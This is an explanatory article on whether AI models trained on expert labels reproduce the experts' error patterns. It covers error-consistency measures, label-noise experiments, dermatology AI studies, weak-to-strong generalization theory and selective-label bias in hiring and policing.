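# Do AI systems reproduce the error patterns of the human experts they learn from?

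## What it means to copy an expert's errors, and how it is measured

Many AI systems learn from people's judgements. A developer collects cases, such as photographs of skin lesions, asks experts for the answer to each, and trains a model to answer new cases as the experts would. Developers have used radiologists' diagnoses to train tools that read medical scans, and paid annotators' ratings to train hate-speech filters. An expert label is an expert's answer used as a training target. Whoever supplies the labels is the supervisor, and the model trained on them is the student. Experts make mistakes, so some labels are wrong. A student may learn those particular mistakes, or it may average them out and make different ones, and its overall accuracy can be the same either way.

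Suppose a dermatologist sorts 100 photographs of moles into benign and malignant, and biopsies later show that 90 of the answers were right. Two models, A and B, also get 90 right. Model A is wrong on seven of the ten photographs that the dermatologist misjudged and on three others. Model B is wrong on one of the dermatologist's ten and on nine others. The models are equally accurate, but their error patterns differ. An error pattern is which cases someone gets wrong and which wrong answers they give. If asked to check the models' output, the dermatologist would catch nine of model B's errors but only three of model A's, assuming the same judgments as before.

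Experts make both random and systematic errors. Random errors vary from one judgement to the next, and nobody can predict them from the case. For example, a doctor shown the same borderline mole twice may give different answers. Systematic errors are mistakes that experts tend to make on a recognisable kind of case, always in the same direction. *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The researchers gathered 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford had biopsied, and asked three dermatologists to call each lesion benign or malignant from the picture alone. The dermatologists recognised 72% of the cancers on the lightest skin and 59% on the darkest. The researchers had matched these two groups of patients for diagnosis, age and sex. With 49 cancers in one group and 48 in the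 other, the gap is about six cancers, and the researchers make no claim about dermatologists in general.

### Expert labels and outcome labels

An outcome label is a training target taken from a later finding or event, such as a biopsy result or a realised profit. In the Stanford study, biopsies also supplied the reference standard, which is the set of answers used to score a judge or a model.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes how outcome labels can also be flawed. Often an outcome is recorded only if an expert made a certain decision, such as ordering a test. Doctors seldom biopsy a lesion that looks harmless, so the Stanford collection contains an unusually large number of ambiguous ones. An outcome can also be a poor proxy for what matters. Models that support child-abuse hotlines predict whether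 a child will end up in foster care, but the worker who takes the call has to decide whether the child is at risk, and not every risk leads to foster care. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from experts on the cases where they judge consistently, and from outcomes elsewhere. They caution that experts may be consistent because they share a false belief, which a model could then copy and which the recorded data alone cannot reveal.

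### Inherited errors

An inherited error is an error that a model makes because its training labels contained it, and would not make if trained on correct labels. To find such errors, a researcher trains the same model twice on the same cases, once with the flawed labels and once with correct ones, and looks for cases that the first version gets wrong and the second gets right. Training involves some chance, so two runs on identical labels will also differ on a few cases. A careful test therefore repeats each run several times.

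*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports a comparison of this kind. The researchers revised the reference answers in MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculation problems, and changed about 27% of them. They then rewarded one model in training for matching the original answers and another for matching the revised ones. Graded against the revised answers on 887 new problems, the first model scored 62.6% and the second 71.4%. Only the training answers differed, so they account for the gap of nearly nine points. The gap is much smaller than the share of answers that changed, which suggests that the first model did not learn every flaw in the originals. However, these were a benchmark's answers, not an individual doctor's opinions. The difference in accuracy is also a net figure, so it does not show which errors disappeared or how many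 new ones arose.

### Other reasons why errors overlap

Few teams train a model twice in this way. More often, a researcher observes that a model and its supervisors fail on similar cases and has to work out why, and copying is one of several possible explanations.

An AI system can make the same errors as the experts it learned from without copying them, because some cases are hard for everyone. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, found that both their AI system and dermatologists were less accurate on the cases over which a panel of dermatologists disagreed. To rule out shared difficulty, researchers can measure how far the supervisor's errors overlap with those of a judge that has no connection to the labels. If that overlap is as large as the student's, difficulty is enough to explain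 the student's overlap. A model trained on outcome labels is a better control here than a second group of doctors, who may hold the same mistaken beliefs as the first.

The input may also lack information that any judge would need. For example, a photograph does not show what a pathologist sees under a microscope. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) showed that changing the input alone can change how much a model's errors overlap with people's. They compared an object-recognition model with people who had seen each picture for a fifth of a second, too briefly to take in fine detail. Without retraining the model or changing any labels, the researchers blurred the pictures before showing them to it. Its overlap with the human errors rose from 0.28 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, while its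 accuracy fell from 78% to the human average of 72%.

A shortage of examples can look much the same from outside. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to tell it from missing information. They split a model's errors on a group of people into three parts. Variance is the part that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, and it shrinks as examples are added. Noise is what remains unpredictable given the available variables, and only measuring further variables reduces it. Bias, in this technical sense, comes from a model too rigid to fit the group. They describe the error on a group, as the number of training examples n grows, by a curve:

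error(n) = α·n^(−β) + δ

More data shrinks the first term but not the floor δ. A gap between groups that closes as n rises is therefore caused by too few examples. If the gap stays open until the researcher adds information such as a patient's history, it is caused by missing information. Chen and colleagues expressly leave biased labels out of their analysis. More labels with the same systematic error would not lower the floor either, so detecting biased labels requires changing the labels themselves.

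The Stanford photographs show that a shortage of examples could easily be mistaken for copying. Daneshjou and colleagues tested a model trained on HAM 10000, a public collection of images, mostly of white patients, in which a laboratory had confirmed every image labelled malignant. They measured the chance that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.57 on the darkest, so it had the same weakness as the dermatologists even though its malignant labels did not depend on a doctor's visual judgment. After further training on the more varied Stanford images, the scores were 0.74 and 0.77. This suggests that the model had seen too few examples of dark skin, but does not prove it. The laboratory had not confirmed every benign label, so some could be cancers that doctors had missed. The further training also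 added biopsy-checked labels as well as darker skin, and either could have contributed to the improvement.

Collections of skin images have too few images of dark skin and too few of everyday conditions such as eczema. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of these shortages by testing four image models on different collections. A model trained on cancer images scored 0.62 on familiar diseases and 0.21 on unfamiliar ones (the score is the share of correct answers, averaged over categories). With the mix of diseases held roughly constant, the models' scores differed by 0.10 to 0.18 between skin tones, and were not always lowest for the darkest skin. These smaller gaps are uncertain because each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images. The researchers had also fitted a simple classifier on top of each model using part of the Stanford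 collection, which may already have narrowed the gap, much as further training did for Daneshjou and colleagues.

### Error consistency, step by step

All of these comparisons need a measure of how much two error patterns overlap, usually error consistency. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced it to compare people with image-recognition networks. It measures how often two judges are both right or both wrong on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. This correction matters because two accurate judges agree on most cases even if they use different methods.

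For the dermatologist and model A, the 100 photographs fall out like this:

| | Model A right | Model A wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist right | 87 | 3 |
| Dermatologist wrong | 3 | 7 |

Observed agreement, pₒ, is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong. Here it is (87 + 7)/100 = 0.94.

Chance agreement, pₑ, is what two judges with these accuracies would reach if their errors had nothing to do with each other. With accuracies a₁ and a₂,

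pₑ = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The second product, 0.01, means that chance alone would produce one shared error in 100 cases. The pair have seven.

Error consistency is the agreement above chance, divided by the most there could be. It has the form of Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) = (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67

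A value of 1 means the two judges err on exactly the same cases, 0 means their errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less than that. Model B shares only one error with the dermatologist, agrees with the dermatologist on 82 cases, and scores exactly 0.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if one judge copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of cases and answers independently on the rest, κ equals that fraction when the two are equally accurate. In the example, copying on two thirds of the cases carries over about 6.7 of the dermatologist's ten errors, and chance on the remaining third adds 0.3, which makes seven. A κ of 0.67 does not show that anyone copied, because shared difficulty can produce the same value. Similar errors do not establish a similar method either.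 Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that work in different ways and always return the same list.

### Where the measure fails

Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can go. Suppose a student makes all ten of the dermatologist's errors and adds 20 of its own. Observed agreement is 0.80, chance agreement is 0.66, and κ is only 0.41, well below model A's score. The model can also be more accurate than the human. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that the best image models now match or beat the best human observers on heavily distorted pictures. Klein and colleagues recommend comparing judges of similar accuracy, or choosing cases on which the human judges are right about half the time, since κ then still measures the fraction copied.

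When one judge makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the other does, and when neither makes any, the formula divides zero by zero. This is a problem when a model is scored against its supervisor's own labels, because the supervisor is then right by definition and κ is 0 however many of the supervisor's errors the model has copied.

κ becomes unreliable when judges are highly accurate, even if they are not perfect. If two judges are each 98% accurate on 100 cases, each makes two errors. κ is −0.02 if they share neither error, 0.49 if they share one and 1 if they share both, so a single photograph can change it by about 0.5. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 cases per judge and an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%. The mole example has too few cases by that standard, and a standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for its κ of 0.67 at roughly 0.4 to 0.9. In medicine,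 good readers are often right more than 90% of the time, so following this advice requires deliberately selecting difficult cases.

The formula also counts only whether each judge was right or wrong, not which wrong answer each gave. This loses no information when the only choices are benign and malignant, because there is only one way to be wrong, but it loses a good deal when there are many possible answers. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two equally accurate systems, one that mistakes bears for cats and another that mistakes bears for books. It compares the problem to marking a multiple-choice exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong option probably share a misunderstanding, or were both misled by an ambiguous question.

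Their measure for this, misclassification agreement, keeps only the cases that both judges get wrong and computes kappa on the wrong answers themselves. Suppose two judges misdiagnose the same 40 rashes, and each answers eczema for 50% of them, psoriasis for 30% and ringworm for 20%. By chance they would give the same wrong answer in 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the cases. If they give the same wrong answer in 30 of the 40, or 75%, misclassification agreement is (0.75 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.60. Goel and colleagues (2025) also compare the answers themselves in CAPA, a variant of error consistency for language models.

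Xu and colleagues' other measure, class-level error similarity, compares how the two judges' wrong answers for each true class, such as psoriasis, are spread over the other classes. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. It weights each class's distance by the number of errors in that class, adds the weighted distances to get a total D, and gives the score as 1/(1 + D). Because the measure doesn't match answers case by case, it needs only a table of each judge's confusions, and researchers can apply it to old studies that published nothing else. Since D grows with the number of errors, scores from tests of different sizes are not comparable. Both measures need errors, and Xu and colleagues warn against relying on them where accuracy is nearly perfect. Misclassification agreement runs out of data first because it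 uses only the errors that the two judges share. If two readers were each 90% accurate on 100 cases, with error patterns as close as those of the dermatologist and model A, it would have seven cases to use.

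## What theory predicts a model takes from flawed labels

A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to fit the labels. Suppose a fraction p of experts would call a certain kind of mole malignant, and the model gives that answer a probability q. Under cross-entropy, the usual training penalty for classifiers, the model's average penalty on such moles is

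L(q) = −p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is zero only at q = p. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model's probability equals the share of experts who would give that answer. The formula does not include the correct diagnosis. More labels from the same experts improve the estimate of p but do not change p.

If experts occasionally misjudge a kind of case at random, the right answer is still the most common label, so a model that outputs its most probable answer will be right on all such cases. But if most experts make the same systematic mistake, that mistake is the most common label, and the model learns it as the answer.

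### A worked example

Suppose a task has two possible answers and two types of case. Type A makes up 90% of cases, and experts err on these at random 20% of the time. Type B makes up the other 10%, and experts err on these 80% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

Suppose experts choose between two possible answers in each case. They are right on 80% of type A cases, which make up 90% of the total, and on 20% of type B cases, which make up the rest. A model that can tell the two types apart, trained on a great many of the experts' labels, learns to give the right answer a probability of 0.8 on type A and 0.2 on type B. If it always outputs the more probable answer, it gets every type A case right and every type B case wrong, so it is 90% accurate. If it instead draws its answers at random from the learned probabilities, as language models often do, it matches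 the experts' accuracy on each type and is 74% accurate overall.

Compare the 90% model with a single expert on new cases:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 72% | 2% |
| Expert wrong | 18% | 8% |

Observed agreement is 0.80 and chance agreement is 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.692, so error consistency is

κ = (0.80 − 0.692)/(1 − 0.692) ≈ 0.35

This is a modest score for a model whose every error is one that four in five experts would make. One reason is that the model and the expert differ in accuracy, which alone caps κ at 0.48. The expert also makes many random errors that the model does not. Even κ between two experts from this pool would be only about 0.17. Comparing the model with a panel makes the inherited errors easier to see, because voting removes much of the random error. Against the majority vote of three experts, κ is about 0.58, and it approaches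 1 as the panel grows.

The 80% error rate on type B matters because it is above one half. If experts erred on 40% of type B cases, the model would get all of them right. With more than two possible answers, the model learns a wrong answer if it is the most common one, even if fewer than half of experts give it. If 40% of dermatologists recognise a rash and 45% call it eczema, the model learns eczema. If the 60% who are wrong are split evenly among three other diagnoses, the model learns the right answer even though most dermatologists miss it. The calculation also assumes the model estimates these shares well. A large network trained for too long on too few cases can memorise individual labels, including random errors.

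### Models of judges

Psychologists saw the benefit of removing random error long before machine learning was common. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had each used 11 personality-test scores to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. The patients already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the scores, without using the diagnoses. Researchers later called this method bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical resampling technique of the same name).

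For 86% of the psychologists, the formula modelled on them predicted the diagnosis better than they did. The average correlation with the diagnosis rose only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31. Formulas fitted to a seventh of the patients still beat 79% of the psychologists on the rest, so the improvement did not come from testing the formulas on the same patients used to fit them.

Goldberg used an equation that splits the improvement into a gain and a loss:

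improvement = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ is how well a linear formula predicts the psychologist's own ratings. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C measures the validity of the part of the psychologist's judgement that a linear formula leaves out. The first term is the gain from consistency, and the second is the loss of valid judgement that the formula could not capture. For the typical psychologist, the gain is about 0.072 and the loss about 0.046, a net improvement of about 0.03.

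Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised the correlation to 0.35. A formula fitted to those averages did slightly worse, at 0.33, as expected if averaging had already removed most of the random error. Both are well below the best linear formula's 0.46. Some of that gap comes from psychologists misweighting the scores in similar ways, which neither averaging nor modelling can correct. Goldberg quoted a warning from Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 book that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce the error.

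Dawes reported in 1971 that bootstrapping also worked for graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The usual explanation was that the formula captured the judge's expertise and applied it without lapses. Dawes and Corrigan tested this in 1974 by comparing models of judges with formulas whose weights were random except for their sign, meaning whether a higher score counts for or against. They generated 10,000 such formulas for each of five studies. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the average correlations with the true values:

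| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

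The random formulas did about as well as the models of judges, and equal weights did better than either. Linear formulas can give similar results with different weights. Dawes notes, for example, that X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 even when X and Y are unrelated. The judges contributed mainly by knowing which information mattered and in which direction. A model that outperforms its judge may therefore contain little of the judge's finer expertise and few of the finer mistakes. But if the judges were wrong about a direction, the formula would apply that error to every case.

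These formulas were also too simple to learn most exceptions. If a psychologist misread one unusual combination of scores, the mistake would barely change a formula's 11 fixed weights. A modern neural network can learn such combinations, so the success of bootstrapping does not show that a network would filter out the same mistakes.

### When a model amounts to a majority vote

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to generative models trained on the work of many experts. In its setting, a randomly chosen expert answers each case, and the model has unlimited data and can fit any pattern. As with a single mole, the model learns the average of the experts' answer distributions. If it samples from that average, its expected score is the average of the experts' expected scores, which cannot exceed that of the best expert.

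A developer can change this by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answers. The model usually raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. As T approaches zero, the model comes to always give the answer that was most common among the experts. This amounts to a majority vote, though the top answer may have less than half the votes. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model at a low enough temperature beats the best expert exactly when that vote does.

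They also described two situations in which the vote is more accurate than the individual experts. In one, a single expert knows the right answers but sometimes picks at random. In the other, each expert is perfect on one kind of case and guesses on the rest. Suppose there are four experts, four equally common kinds of case and four possible answers. Each expert knows the answer in 25% of cases and guesses correctly in a quarter of the rest, so is right about 44% of the time. In any given case, one expert knows the answer and three guess, so the right answer has an average probability of about 0.44 and each wrong answer about 0.19. The vote is therefore right every time.

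Both situations depend on mistakes being spread randomly over the possible answers. If the three experts who did not know the answer all had the same misconception, the wrong answer would have a probability of 0.75 and win the vote. A model that beats the best expert can also still repeat errors it learned from the experts. In the example with types A and B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises accuracy on type A from 80% to 94% but lowers it on type B from 20% to 6%. At a temperature of zero, accuracy is 100% on type A and 0% on type B. Overall accuracy rises from 74% to 85% to 90%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would miss the decline on type B. The next section describes how Zhang and colleagues tested their prediction on models trained on human chess games.

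### Errors that the student cannot represent

Even a consistent expert mistake can disappear if the model cannot learn it. Suppose every malignant mole has an irregular border and no benign one does. Experts call most irregular moles malignant but usually call the pale ones benign. A model given only the border cannot learn this exception. Experts label 68% of all irregular moles malignant, including the pale ones, so the model calls every irregular mole malignant and is right every time. A model that is also given colour learns the exception and calls the pale ones benign.

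Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general result of this kind. Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding, from experiments with language models, that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker one. Their theorem concerns numerical predictions scored by average squared error. Write f for the truth, g for the supervisor's labels and s for the student's predictions after training. Then

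error of s ≤ error of g − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between s and g. For instance, if the supervisor's error is 5 and the trained student still differs from its labels by 3, the student's error is at most 2.

The proof is geometric. Treat f, g and s as points, with squared distance as error. Training picks the point s closest to g among all those that the student can represent. Suppose that f is also among them, and that any mixture of two representable points is representable too, a property called convexity. The student could then move from s a little way towards f, but this cannot bring it closer to g, because s is already the closest point. The angle at s between the directions to f and to g must therefore be at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem, in its version for right or obtuse angles, then gives

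‖g − f‖² ≥ ‖s − f‖² + ‖g − s‖²

which is the theorem rearranged.

The result requires squared error, a convex set of possible students, a student that can represent the truth, and training that finds the best fit. Convexity holds when a developer retrains only the last, linear layer of a network. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version, with extra error terms, for students that can only approximate the truth and train on a limited number of labels. The guarantee does not cover a student that differs from its labels because training stopped too early, so disagreement with the supervisor is not always a good sign. A student that reproduces the labels perfectly has zero misfit, and therefore zero guaranteed gain.

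*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the theorem to classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) then removed the need for convexity and for a student that can represent the truth. Its bound holds on average over the randomness of training and has a leftover term that can cancel the gain. That term vanishes when the student matches the average of all the supervisors it might have learned from, so here too the student benefits by averaging out chance variation. The analysis also suggests that more decisive predictions help the student beat its supervisor, in line with the result on low temperature.

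Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, reached a less favourable conclusion. In their set-up, a pretrained model mixes several hidden ways of answering, and the new task requires them in different proportions. The supervisor's labels for that task are biased. They proved that training on those labels leaves an error that more data cannot remove, even if the strong model revises the labels first. This is consistent with the misfit theorem, which guarantees that the student is at least as good as its supervisor but not that it reaches the truth.

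### Which errors the student inherits

The misfit theorem limits the total error but does not identify the errors that remain. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact breakdown for a student that learns by linear projection, meaning that it keeps whatever part of the labels it can represent and drops the rest. The supervisor's error then has two parts, E_in, which the student can represent, and E_out, which it cannot:

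supervisor's error = E_in + E_out

student's error = E_in + A

where A is the part of the truth that the student cannot represent. The student inherits E_in in full and filters out E_out. If it can represent the whole truth, A is zero and the improvement is E_out, which is then exactly the misfit. Li and Cai credit this single-supervisor result to earlier work and extend it to several supervisors.

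A supervisor's accuracy therefore does not determine how well a student learns from it. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 when most of the supervisors' error falls outside what the student can represent, but 6, worse than the supervisors' own, when most of it falls within. A developer who weights supervisors by accuracy may also give almost no weight to one whose large errors the student would have filtered out.

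In theory, whether a model learns human experts' errors depends on what it can represent. A large network that can recognise the cases on which experts err systematically can usually learn the error too. A simple model filters out errors it can't represent, but this filtering weakens as models become more capable, unless the extra capability leads them to disregard the labels.

Comparing several supervisors' labels shows how their errors differ, but not what error they share. Suppose two radiologists measure a tumour at 12 and 14 millimetres. If its true size is 13, their errors are −1 and +1. If it is 18, their errors are −6 and −4. The measurements are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which true size is correct. Li and Cai make the general argument that adding any amount to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged. This is the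 formal counterpart of De-Arteaga and colleagues' caution about shared false beliefs.

The missing information can change what a developer should do. Li and Cai construct two situations with identical inputs, labels and trained students. In one, the student trained on the first supervisor has an error 3 lower than that supervisor's, and in the other its error is 1 higher. Without any correct labels, every method for telling whether training helps will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two situations, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

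A limited number of correct labels can be enough to choose the best weights for m supervisors, because the developer has to estimate at most m − 1 unknown quantities (four for five supervisors), however large the student is. All of these results assume squared error and a single linear method of learning, with settings that do not depend on the labels. They cover a linear layer on top of a fixed network, but not ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network. Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data.

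### Labels that depend on past decisions

Some outcomes, such as interview results, are recorded only for the people a decision-maker selected. Economists have shown that models trained on such records can either preserve or weaken the decision-makers' bias.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a recruiter who can interview one of two candidates of different types. One type is stronger, but the recruiter prefers the other, and picks the stronger candidate only when random changes in mood outweigh this preference. The training data record a 1 for a candidate who was interviewed and passed, and a 0 for everyone else. Let q be the share of choices in which the recruiter picks the stronger candidate, p₁ that candidate's chance of passing and p₀ the other's. A model trained on these data learns a score of q·p₁ for the stronger type and (1 − q)·p₀ for the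 other, and always picks the type with the higher score.

Suppose the stronger candidate passes 60% of the time and the other 30%. Each candidate's score is how often the recruiter picks them multiplied by how often they pass. If the recruiter picks the stronger one in 40% of choices, the scores are 0.24 and 0.18, so the model always picks the stronger candidate, although the recruiter usually did not. If the recruiter picks the stronger one in only 20% of choices, the scores are 0.12 and 0.24, so the model never picks the stronger candidate and does worse than the recruiter. The model favors the stronger candidate when the recruiter picks them more than one third of the time. A wider gap in ability lowers this threshold, so a little noise in the recruiter's choices is enough to correct the most harmful biases.

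A pure imitator trained on the recruiter's choices would pick the weaker candidate in both situations, since the recruiter usually did. The model picks the stronger candidate in the first situation only because its labels also include interview results. Its scores are still biased there, rating the stronger candidate 1.33 times as good as the weaker one when the true ratio is 2. Cowgill assumes that data are plentiful and that the noise is random and unrelated to the candidates' quality. If experts are more consistent than novices but at least as biased, their past decisions could be worse training data even though their judgements are better on average.

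A field experiment at a large company gave results in line with the model. The company had trained an algorithm to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would pass its interviews, and let it overrule human screeners in randomly selected cases. Candidates only the algorithm chose were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates both it and the screeners chose. Cowgill found the strongest effects among applicants whom recruiters had seldom selected but had judged inconsistently, including people without referrals or degrees from elite colleges.

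Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, found that bias can even reverse. In their main example, police officers decide whom to search for contraband. They rely partly on behaviour that the records leave out, and biased officers search Black pedestrians at a lower level of suspicion than white ones. Suppose that in both groups half the people behave suspiciously, and that 30% of these carry contraband, compared with 10% of the others. Unbiased officers search only the suspicious half. Officers with a strong bias search every Black pedestrian but still only the suspicious half of white pedestrians. What a model predicts for Black pedestrians depends on its training target:

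| Training target | Unbiased officers | Biased officers |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying contraband, among people searched | 30% | 20% |
| Searched or not, among everyone | 50% | 100% |
| Searched and found carrying, with everyone else counted as 0 | 15% | 20% |

The predictions for white pedestrians stay the same as in the first column. With the first target, the officers' bias makes Black pedestrians appear less risky than white ones, because searches of people who did not behave suspiciously lower the average. With the other two, Black pedestrians appear more risky, and the model inherits the bias. A lower score can be the more accurate one. Here the true rate is 20% in both groups, so the 30% for white pedestrians is too high.

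Reversal requires that outcomes exist only for the people officers select, that biased officers apply a different threshold to one group, and that officers use relevant information missing from the data. Rambachan and Roth also assume that officers record what they find honestly. If officers plant or ignore evidence, the outcomes themselves are biased. Reversal may also fail if the model can neither use race nor infer it from other variables.

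To illustrate the theory, they removed some records of searches in New York from 2008 to 2013 to simulate different degrees of bias. As the simulated bias increased, fewer Black pedestrians fell in the riskier half under the first target, and more did under the other two.

Cowgill's training target is of the third kind because it counts candidates who were never interviewed as failures. Rambachan and Roth's result therefore implies that the more biased the recruiter is, the lower the trained model scores the candidates the recruiter dislikes. The same holds in Cowgill's theoretical model, where stronger bias reduces q. The trained model can still be less biased than the recruiter because it compares the two scores and applies the result every time. In the example, a recruiter who chose the stronger candidate in 40% of cases produced a model that did so in all of them.

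## Experiments in which the teacher's errors are known

With most training data, nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong. To create cases where the errors are known, researchers have added errors to the labels themselves, asked people to relabel images that already have trusted labels, and chosen tasks, such as chess, where a computer can check the answers. They can then compare what a student model learned with the mistakes in its labels.

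### Planted errors and real ones

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on correctly labelled images plus copies with randomly chosen labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 randomly labelled copies for each correct label. With 100 copies, about 11% of an image's labels were correct on average, because some random labels are right by chance, and each of the nine wrong digits made up slightly under 10%. A network trained on these labels still classified 91% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, a larger network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one.

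The correct digit was the most common label by only about one percentage point, but a network trained on enough examples can detect a difference that small. It needs more examples when the labels are noisier. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when random ones outnumbered them ten to one, and about 10,000 when the ratio was fifty to one.

Rolnick and colleagues then skewed the errors toward one wrong digit. With 20 noisy labels for each correct one, they increased that digit's share until it was as common as the correct digit. Accuracy barely changed until the two were almost equally common, then dropped to roughly 50%, about what a choice between two equally common labels would give. They did not test a wrong digit that was more common than the correct one.

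With ten possible answers and evenly spread errors, the right answer remains the most common label until 90% of the labels are wrong. If every error goes to the same wrong answer, the limit drops to 50%. Both limits assume that errors are random across images, as they were here, where every handwritten 4 was equally likely to be mislabeled. Systematic errors are not random, so a model can learn them even when the great majority of labels are right.

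*Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (2023) describes an attempt to plant systematic errors in the labels of 1,000 chest X-rays of children, half of them with pneumonia. The researchers changed between 5% and 25% of the labels. In some versions all the errors were false alarms, in others all were missed cases, and the rest had both. As errors increased, the chance that the model ranked a random pneumonia image above a random normal one fell from 0.79 to as low as 0.65. The direction of the errors made no statistically significant difference.

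However, the researchers chose which images to mislabel at random. The errors were all in the same direction, but nothing in an image showed whether its label was wrong, so the model could not learn to miss a particular kind of pneumonia. The score also depends only on how the model ranks the images, so it would not show whether the model generally diagnosed pneumonia too often or too rarely. The researchers attributed the decline mainly to overfitting, in which the model kept improving on its training images but not on others. Adding a penalty for giving different answers to flipped versions of the same image kept the score between 0.75 and 0.84. The researchers thought it would be nearly impossible to correct a bias that all readers shared.

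Real annotators' errors do more damage than random ones. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to relabel the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with three workers for each image. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong. For comparison, the researchers generated synthetic labels with the same rates of confusion between classes. If workers called a certain share of trucks automobiles, so did the synthetic labels, but for randomly chosen trucks. They trained the same kind of network on both, and tested it on images with trusted labels:

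| Training labels | Share wrong | Accuracy, synthetic errors | Accuracy, workers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels | 0% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Majority vote of three workers | 9% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| One worker per image | 17% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 86.7% | 77.7% |

With one worker labeling each image, the workers' errors lowered the network's accuracy by 7.9 points. The same errors on random images lowered it by only 1.9 points, so the other 6.0 points depend on which images the workers got wrong. Voting, which leaves the errors that two or three workers share, halved the number of wrong labels but recovered only 2.8 points.

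The workers shared more errors than chance would produce. All three were right on 59.8% of the images and unanimous on 60.3%, so they must have given the same wrong answer on about 0.5%, or 240 images. If errors had fallen on images at random and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, this would have happened on about three images. Part of the excess arises because people confuse certain pairs of classes, such as trucks and automobiles. But Wei and colleagues also grouped similar images within each class and found that the pattern of errors differed from group to group, which confusion between classes alone would not explain.

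They also collected one label per image for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 40% of these labels were wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was a wrong one, which in theory is enough for a model to learn the wrong label as the correct one. Some of these errors are debatable, though. The trusted labels classify a photograph of a man holding a flatfish as "flatfish", but workers tended to label such pictures "man".

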